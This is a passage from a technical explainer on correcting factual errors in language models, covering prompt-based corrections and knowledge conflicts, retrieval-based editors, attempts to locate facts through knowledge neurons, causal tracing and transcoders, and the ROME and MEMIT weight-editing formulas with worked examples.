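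Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between Longpre's results and Xie's to how coherent the passages were, but this experiment did not vary coherence. The results also complicate that explanation, because four of the five models complied at least 96% of the time when given a single sentence with no supporting detail. Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of passage directly, so coherence probably mattered for the models of 2023, but it may matter much less for newer ones.

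GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, while GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 33.7% under a similar instruction. These results come from different tests as well as different models. Sun, Bai and Dredze used plausible passages from real sources, while Jeripity Venkata used a name picked at random and warned the model that the document might contain errors.

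The phrasing of a statement also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts and phrased it in 19 ways. They tested each model only on facts it already had right. They asked it one yes-or-no question about the true claim and one about the false claim, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the true claim and accepted the false one. Across 16 models of 1 to 30 billion weights, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, as were formal wording, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. Hedged claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of what somebody else believes were less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones did.

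The obvious choice for an operator is a command, such as "Remember that a unicorn has one horn." However, all these statements were false, so the ranking might be different for true ones.

Two experiments on capital cities show how much the format of a prompt affects whether a model follows a false statement in it. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, gave Llama 3 models a sentence naming the wrong capital of a country and then asked for the capital. The model with 8 billion weights followed the sentence in 0.46% of 870 cases. (It followed 77% of the false sentences about Olympic gold medallists, who are much more obscure.) Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also gave an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model a sentence with the wrong capital, but they then began the same sentence again for the model to finish, instead of asking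 a question. The model gave the true capital only 17% of the time.

Part of the difference may come from the model version. Li and colleagues used the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, and Du and colleagues found that base models of this size and family were considerably easier to persuade. But repeating the start of a sentence word for word also encourages the model to copy the rest.

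### How copying competes with recall

The usual explanation is that different parts of the transformer supply information from the prompt and from the weights. Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads, and some heads find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copy what came next. If the prompt contains "A unicorn has one horn", these heads raise the probability of "one" when the model reaches "A unicorn has" again. The MLP layers add whatever the weights associate with unicorns, and the answer with the larger total becomes more probable. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of earlier work, a correction can fail because the copying heads don't carry the text through to the answer or because the MLP layers add enough stored knowledge to outweigh it.

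Li and colleagues worked out this competition for a very small transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. It has two tasks. In one, it recalls the answer that goes with a subject. In the other, it finds the previous occurrence of a trigger word and copies the word after it. They showed that a single second layer can do both, using four strengths. $C_1$ sets how strongly the layer attends to the word it could copy, and $C_3$ how strongly it then promotes that word. $C_2$ and $C_4$ do the same for the subject and its stored answer. Attention grows exponentially with the first strength in each pair, so when a prompt triggers both tasks at once, the model gives the stored answer if

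$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$$

and the copied word otherwise. The strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the training text contained. This fits the experiments in which famous facts were harder to override, and it suggests that a correction is weakest against a misconception that many pages repeat.

The small model has no MLP layers, so its attention has to store the facts as well as do the copying. Real models also seem to mix the two jobs. Li and colleagues switched off parts of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, one at a time, and measured the effect on the probability of the true capital. Switching off almost any part lowered that probability when the prompt contained no false statement, but raised it when the prompt contained a coherent false passage. Across the model's 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one MLP block raised the probability when switched off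 in every condition tested.

An attention head's role depends on the input it receives from earlier layers. Earlier researchers had sorted heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", hoping to shift the balance between memory and context by switching off one group. But of the four heads with the most influence when a single sentence was false, two had the opposite effect when the false text was a coherent passage. Changing several helpful heads at once can also do less good than changing a few, because each change alters the input to later heads.

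To get around this, Li and colleagues first use four example facts to choose a handful of heads whose effect is consistent across different kinds of conflict. They then run the model twice, saving what these heads produce on the first run and adding a scaled copy of it back in on the second. This worked very well for protecting stored knowledge. With coherent false passages, the share of true answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 0.2% to 83%, averaged over six kinds of fact. An instruction to rely on memory raised it only to 20%.

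Correcting a fact means pushing the model in the other direction, towards the prompt, and the gains in that direction were smaller. Averaged over five tests, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 35% to 67% for Llama 2 and from 43% to 67% for Llama 3. On passages with altered names, like those of Longpre and colleagues, Llama 3's share rose only from 19% to 35%. The method also makes the model more receptive to everything in the prompt, including any errors, and it requires access to the model's internal states, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

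### Outdated programming interfaces

Programmers run into the same conflict when a software library changes. A new version may remove functions that other programs call, and a model trained on older code will keep calling them until somebody tells it about the change.

Bae and colleagues imitated this situation with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They had each model solve short Python problems and picked out a function or operator from its solution. Then they told the model that Python had removed this item and asked for a new solution. All three models still used the item most of the time. The larger two followed the prompt more often than the smallest, whereas in the questions about capitals and medallists, larger models had followed it less often.

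In another version of the test, the prompt also named a replacement that worked exactly like the old function and had the same name with "new_" in front. The 8-billion-weight model often used both functions, even though naming a replacement should have made the task easier. Code that did follow the instruction was also less likely to be correct than when the prompt named no replacement. Among cases in which the same model had ignored the prompt, adjusting its internal states made it comply in 6% on one set of problems and 11% on another.

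The removals were all invented, and some were hard to believe. The models complied least with one of these, the claim that Python had dropped a basic operator. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, so the coding systems that programmers now use may well do much better.

Still, unlike in the other experiments, where the model reads a statement and immediately answers a question about it, here it has to apply the statement while doing another job, without being asked whether the function exists. This is much closer to the news report about unicorns in the Andes, in which the number of horns is a passing detail. A high score on direct questions may therefore overstate how well a prompt corrects longer pieces of writing.

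### Storing corrections outside the model

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator has to repeat the correction in every conversation, which becomes wasteful as corrections accumulate. At ten tokens each, about a hundred corrections would fill GPT-2's 1,024-token context window. Current models have room for far more, but most of the corrections would still be irrelevant to any given question.

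Storing the corrections outside the model and fetching them when needed answers this objection. Researchers use the term "in-context editing" for supplying a new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, often with a few worked examples of how to use the fact. A memory-based editor automates this by keeping a collection of corrections and comparing each incoming question with them. If a correction applies, the editor passes it on with the question; otherwise, the original model answers as before. The operator can revise or withdraw a correction by changing a line of text, and can reuse the collection when a new model replaces the old one.

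Such a system has to find the right correction and then get the model to follow it. If it finds the correction with probability $r$, and the model uses a correction properly with probability $f$, the chance that the correction succeeds is

$$P=r\times f$$

Kortukov and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so their 77% is an estimate of $f$ alone. If the search found the right document nine times out of ten, the result would be about 69%. Finding the unicorn correction should be easy when the user mentions unicorns, but it is harder when the user asks for a story about the animals on the Scottish royal coat of arms, one of which is a unicorn.

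Retrieving the wrong text can also make answers worse. When Xie and colleagues gave models a single passage unrelated to the question, ChatGPT gave its original answer only 10% of the time and mostly chose "uncertain". The smallest Llama 2 model picked an irrelevant answer from the passage 92% of the time. The instructions steered models towards the supplied evidence, which probably made the effect worse. Even so, if a search treated all horned animals alike, it could retrieve a note about unicorns for a question about Triceratops and spoil the answer.

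Old documents in the collection are another hazard, because a search may return the correction together with a page that contains the error. GPT-4's answers split about evenly when it was given such mixed evidence, even when two passages supported the change and one opposed it. The operator should therefore add the correction and remove the pages it replaces. The collection also needs protection against tampering, since models that accept a true sentence from it will usually accept a false one.

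Even when the prompt contains the right correction, the model may not apply it to every phrasing of the question. Kortukov and colleagues describe a 2023 test of in-context editing, *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, in which a single new sentence usually changed the answer to the direct question but was less reliable for paraphrases. In their own experiments, a wrong answer that appeared in the document still influenced the model when the prompt included worked examples. Finetuning the model for the task reduced that influence but did not eliminate it.

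## Experiments that look for where a fact is stored

Correcting a fact in a model's weights instead of its prompt requires deciding which weights to change. GPT-J, an open model, has about 6 billion. According to its model card, *GPT-J 6B*, it has 28 layers, and each passes on a state of 4,096 numbers. The MLP in each layer uses one matrix to widen the state to 16,384 numbers and another to reduce it back to 4,096. Each matrix has 67,108,864 entries, so the MLPs together contain about 3.8 billion weights, or 62% of the model.

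Researchers search for facts by experiment because a model's weights have no labels. Reading a single matrix at one entry per second would take more than two years, and the reader wouldn't recognise a fact about unicorns in the numbers. In these experiments, researchers record which parts of a model are active when it states a fact, or they interfere with a part and see whether the answer changes.

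### MLP layers as key-value memories

Most of these searches concentrate on the MLPs, largely because of an analogy with a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the output of an MLP can be written as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the layer, $k_i$ (the key) is neuron $i$'s row of weights in the first matrix, and $v_i$ (the value) is its row in the second. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. If $x$ resembles a key, the layer adds a large amount of the matching value to the state.

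Geva and colleagues studied which text activates the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

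The keys respond to patterns in text, few of which look like facts. For example, one key in the fifth layer responded mainly to passages ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or a group of journalists.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token matched the one that came next in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and matched at most 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but it means very few neurons work as a simple lookup from a passage to its next word.

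A single neuron also rarely determines the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". The key-value formula describes the arithmetic exactly, but that doesn't mean each fact has its own entry. If a model's MLPs supply the number of horns on a unicorn, they probably do so by combining the effects of hundreds of neurons.

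### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a much stronger claim: that a handful of neurons express each fact. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

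where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is only a fraction $\alpha$ of that. As written, the integral equals $P(\bar{w})-P(0)$, which is the probability the right answer would lose if someone switched the neuron off. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. It then compared about nine wordings of the same fact and discarded neurons that appeared for only a few of them, since those probably responded to the wording rather than the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in BERT's MLPs.

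That figure has attracted a lot of attention, but the researchers partly chose it. They adjusted the last filter for each type of fact until the average number of neurons left was between two and five. A looser filter would have kept more neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that four are enough to hold a fact.

These neurons do affect the model's answers. Switching them off reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead picked neurons by high activation alone, switching them off changed the probability by only 1.5%. Still, a 29% reduction would lower a right answer's probability from 0.9 to about 0.64, which would usually leave it as the most likely answer.

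The researchers also tried to change facts by altering the values of these neurons. This made the intended new answer BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of the facts and changed the top prediction to some other answer for another 14.1%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons never produced the intended answer.

Niu and colleagues showed that the method finds neurons for grammar just as readily. They applied it to BERT's choice between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Both were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, though that word can come before a singular noun as well as a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns",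 meaning patterns of words appearing together, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

Even in tests of grammar, changing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on facts in two other models, where the method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

This kind of search will find a few neurons for almost any regularity in a model's output, so finding some for the unicorn's horn would not show that the fact is stored only there. For correcting a fact, this is more useful to know than whether such patterns count as "knowledge", which matters little.

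### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues searched every position in the sentence with a method they called causal tracing, which requires running the model on the same prompt at least three times.

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves all its internal states.
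2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which blurs the subject so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, the subject stays blurred, but the researcher replaces the state at one token and one layer with the saved one. The later layers then carry on as usual.

The researcher repeats the last step for every token and layer. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state must have carried information about the answer.

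In GPT-J, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. These figures come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who measured the effect of restoring a state as the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

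If restoring some state brought "Seattle" back to 0.4, for example, the effect would be $(0.4-0.001)/(0.923-0.001)$, or about 43%.

Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Blurring the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, the most at layer 15 of 48, on the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle"). Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them.

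As a further check, they restored states while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted output. Restoring the lowest layers then did almost nothing, so the benefit of a clean early state must depend on the later MLPs that process it. Holding attention to its corrupted output instead did not have this effect.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. On this account, a model given "A unicorn has" would retrieve the fact that unicorns have one horn at "unicorn", before processing "has".

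Causal tracing finds the states that carry a fact, but not necessarily the weights that produced it. It also can't locate a fact precisely by layer. Restoring one MLP's contribution usually has too little effect to measure, so researchers restore five or ten neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues found that changing this number moved the apparent location of many facts. With ten layers, effects clustered around layer 5, and with fewer they shifted towards layer 1. Niu and colleagues report that the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappears when they trace grammar, and that many individual facts don't show it either.

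Tracing also would not show why GPT-2 gave the unicorn "four" horns in the middle of a story. It needs a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The number of horns on a unicorn is", so it would show only how GPT-2 arrives at "one" there.

### Comparing the traced layer with the best layer to edit

The obvious place to change a fact seems to be where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose where to edit when they developed ROME, a method that replaces one fact by changing one MLP matrix. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default. MEMIT, a later version, spreads the change over several layers.

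Hase and colleagues tested this assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one. For many of them the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT can successfully change facts. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, repeating this at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

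$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

The size of the tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well ROME edited a fact there. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

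The layer probably explains as much as 94.7% of the variance mainly because the last layer tested differs from all the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. This also left very little variance for tracing to explain, but the conclusion holds on a measure that left more. When the researchers scored edits by whether they carried over to paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

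Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing goals, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning. The table shows the largest increase in variance explained, in percentage points, that tracing gave with any of the four methods.

| Goal of the edit | Largest gain from adding the tracing effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the right answer with a false one | 0.2 |
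| Bring back the answer the model gave when the subject was blurred | 1.5 |
| Make the right answer less probable | 0.3 |
| Make the right answer more probable | 1.1 |
| Get the right answer even though the subject is blurred | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with the last goal, which closely imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use. It helped very little with making a right answer more probable, which is what correcting GPT-2's unicorn slip would require.

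The results were much the same for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise. Knowing the location made almost no difference even for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where it ought to be most useful. However, all the facts were short English statements, and neither model had more than about 6 billion weights.

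Tracing helped with editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But the researchers couldn't use it to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) extends the comparison to models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. In two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo then edited four layers at a time, moving through the model, and compared the success rates with the tracing results. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream.

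In Dream, edits kept working in layers well past the point where the tracing effect had faded. Faulty tracing doesn't explain this mismatch, because two other ways of locating facts agreed with the tracing almost perfectly. In a smaller diffusion model, tracing was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded only 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the last token.

The 0.98 for LLaDA is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, which can rise and fall together across the layers even if tracing doesn't help predict which layer is best to edit for a given fact. They chose their editing layers by trying different ones, and anyone correcting a model should probably do the same.

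### Why finding a fact and changing it can come apart

Part of the explanation is that all layers add to the same running state, so an edit can override a fact from a layer that played no part in storing it. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes another layer add 10 to the score for "Paris". "Paris" wins by 4, although the six layers still add what they did before. The sum is not quite this simple in a real model, because what each layer adds also depends on what earlier layers have added.

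Hase and colleagues offer this hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. But later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where the information enters. Meng and colleagues take earlier research on swapping a transformer's layers to show that the order barely matters, while Hase and colleagues take it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

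Models also seem to have several ways of arriving at the same answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to recall a fact. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" without further processing of the state at "Merkel". In their illustration, this was layer 9.

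The researchers then tried to skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. In the skipped layers, they replaced the states for Merkel with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers. The model still answered "German" when they skipped to layer 4, but answered "English" when they skipped to layer 5. From layer 4, they could skip to layer 8 without changing the answer.

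Hochman and colleagues did this for a varied set of facts in two models with 8 billion weights each. Most facts needed more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. When the researchers continued the search into later layers, they found at least one alternative set for most facts. These alternatives were longer, and the models don't normally rely on them, but their existence suggests that disabling one route to an old answer may leave another available.

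Hochman and colleagues also use this to explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If the state for a subject must change several times before the answer is available, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of those changes, wherever the fact is stored.

A single neuron usually helps store many facts. GPT-J has 458,752 neurons in its MLPs and probably stores far more facts than that, so each fact could hardly have its own neuron. In BERT, two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while two facts of different types shared almost none. Dai and colleagues also disabled the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for birthplaces. Perplexity, which rises as the model assigns the right answers lower probability, then doubled for birthplaces but rose by only 1% for other kinds of fact.

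So some of these neurons appear to deal with birthplaces in general. Similarly, a neuron that helps supply the number of horns on a unicorn might do the same for Triceratops, and changing it could spoil both answers.

### Tracing recall with learned features

Many researchers now try to separate the overlapping roles of neurons before they trace anything. As *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the usual assumption is that a model represents many distinct features, each spread over several neurons, with each neuron taking part in several features. A transcoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a separate, much wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input:

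$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the copy of its output, and $f$ lists how active each feature is. A transcoder has almost the same form as the MLP, but it has many more units, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. Because so few are active at once, each is more likely to have a single meaning.

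The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most, much as Geva's students did with keys. Then they often turn the feature up or down to check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) used this approach in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* to study facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. For these facts, a model has to choose the answer that fits the date. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and asked about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024.

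To find the features that influenced an answer, they built a matrix $A$ containing the direct effect of each feature on every other one and on the output. Effects can also pass through intermediate features. $A^2$ covers routes with one feature in between, $A^3$ routes with two, and so on, so the total influence is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

This works only if attention is held at its values for that prompt, which makes the remaining calculation linear. The method can therefore show which information reached the answer, but not why attention moved it there.

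After filtering, about 17,000 candidate features remained for each prompt. Govindan and colleagues narrowed them down by comparing prompts and by looking only at the position of the year in prompts that began with a phrase like "In 2020". They found 31 features, all in layers 4 to 7, that were active whatever the year was. Other features responded only to a particular year, and some of these had labels that referred to events, such as "coronavirus pandemic".

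The researchers tested the 31 general features by reversing the features' activations and checking whether the model still took the date into account. They subtracted the probability of the answer the model gives for a stated year from the probability of the answer it gives when asked about the most recent case. For 2020, the difference was $-0.052$ before the reversal and $+0.036$ after it, so the model no longer favoured the answer for the stated year. Reversing 31 random features left the difference at $-0.050$.

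This is more specific than causal tracing, which can only identify a token and a range of layers. But the features Govindan and colleagues found deal with dates across many questions, and none of them represents the fact that a certain person held a certain office in 2022. They also found that the model processes dates in several layers in parallel, and warn that changing one layer may not be enough to control how the model handles dates.

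It is also unclear how much transcoders add to a study of the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input activations.

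Someone correcting the fact about unicorns could use a transcoder to list the features active at "unicorn" and test which of them make "one" more probable. Increasing such a feature's activation would change the answer only while the intervention continued, because the feature is part of the transcoder, not the model.

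## Changing a fact by editing the weights

An editor who has picked a layer by trial still has to work out what to change in it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues, calculates the change with a formula, and an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

### The ROME formula

ROME changes $W$, the second matrix of an MLP. At each token, the MLP's neuron activations form a list called the key, $k$. The matrix turns this key into a value, $v=Wk$, which the layer adds to the running state. At the last token of "unicorn", the key represents the animal, and the value is the information the layer adds about it. The edit must make $W$ produce a new value $v_*$ for the unicorn's key $k_*$.

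To get $k_*$, the editor runs the model on short random texts that end in "unicorn" and averages the activations at that point. The random openings make the edit depend less on any one context. Without them, ROME's overall score in Meng and colleagues' tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The editor has to search for $v_*$, because nobody knows in advance which list of numbers represents "has one horn". Without changing any weights, the editor replaces the MLP's output at "unicorn" with a trial list and adjusts the list for up to 20 steps, until the model completes "The number of horns on a unicorn is" with "one". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "unicorn is a", so that the model still treats a unicorn as an animal.

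Many matrices would turn $k_*$ into $v_*$, and ROME uses the one that disturbs the old associations least. If the columns of $K$ are the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values, the new matrix $\hat W$ has to

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K-V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_*=v_*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best fit to the old pairs, which means $WKK^T=VK^T$. The new requirement adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier): $\hat WKK^T=VK^T+\Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives $(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^T$. Solving for $\hat W$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, gives

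$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value $W$ gives now. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines which keys the change responds to. The key covariance $C$ measures how much the old keys use each direction, and its inverse makes the change respond less to the directions they use most. Since nobody has a list of all the old keys, Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

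"Rank one" means that the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In GPT-J, the column and the row have 20,480 numbers in total, which determine the change to all 67 million entries in the matrix. An edit can therefore alter almost every weight in the matrix, but it is still narrow because it has little effect on keys unlike $k_*$.

The formula also shows a difficulty with correcting GPT-2's unicorn. If the model already completes the plain sentence with "one", $v_*$ is nearly equal to $Wk_*$, so the edit changes almost nothing. To prevent the error, the editor would probably have to run the search on prompts where the model makes it, such as the opening of a story.

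### A worked example

An example with two-number keys shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that each key's value initially equals the key itself. The edited subject has the key $k_*=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the editor wants its value to be $v_*=(1,\,0)$.

The gap is $(1,0)-(0.6,0.8)=(0.4,-0.8)$. The bottom of the fraction is $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$, so $\Lambda$ equals the gap, and

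$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.24&0.32\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 0), a similar subject | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) |

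The edit works exactly for its own subject and has no effect on a key at right angles to it, but it leaks into a similar one. For any other key $k'$, the share of the change that leaks is

$$\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k'}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

which is 0.6 for the key $(1,0)$. If that were the key for Triceratops, correcting the unicorn would move the value for Triceratops 60% as far.

The covariance reduces the leak in directions that many old keys share. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contains many keys along the first axis, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. The leak into $(1,0)$ then falls to $0.15/0.73$, or about 21%. But the leak into $(0,1)$, a direction that few old keys use, rises from 80% to about 110%.

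### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts with a false replacement for each. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. They used three main scores:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts.
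- The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, such as other organisations based in Ankara. It is the share for which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

A model so damaged that it could only guess would score about 50% on all three. The table gives the results for GPT-J on 2,000 records, with one fact edited at a time.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
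|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Finetuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After plain finetuning, the model also gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects in nearly every case. Capped finetuning mostly taught it the new answer for one wording of the question. ROME avoided both problems, though it lost about four points on neighbouring subjects.

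These scores record only which of two answers is ahead. If an edit raises the new answer from 1% to 6% and the old one drops to 5%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will usually say something else. The rewrite score that Hase and colleagues used, the share of the possible increase that an edit achieves, would be only about 5% here. ROME averaged 99% on this stricter measure at layer 6 of GPT-J. Their paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. Their neighbourhood score measures how far the new answer's probability $p$ moves for a similar subject:

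$$1-\frac{|p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5+|p_{\text{before}}-0.5|}$$

This measure is 1 if the probability stays the same and 0 if the probability changes as much as possible. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 gives 0.67.

Longer text gives a better idea of what an edit does. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, a detail that was not in the edit. But after they edited it to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game in one sample as a standard for Microsoft Office, an error they call "essence drift". Fifteen volunteers compared samples for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text as text from capped finetuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

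The location of the edit also matters. When Meng and colleagues instead finetuned the attention weights in a late layer to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model gave the new location in response to the original prompt but placed the tower in France when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?"

### MEMIT and many facts at once

ROME handles one fact, and repeating it soon causes trouble. In the experiments of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, it still worked well on GPT-J after ten edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. Their own method, MEMIT, computes one change for a whole batch of facts. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ the gaps between wanted and current values, the change to the matrix is

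$$\Delta=RK_1^T\,(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a number that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones.

As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main difference is that ROME requires an exact match for the new fact, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. In the worked example with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT would move only halfway, turning $(0.6,0.8)$ into $(0.8,0.4)$, and the leak into $(1,0)$ would also halve.

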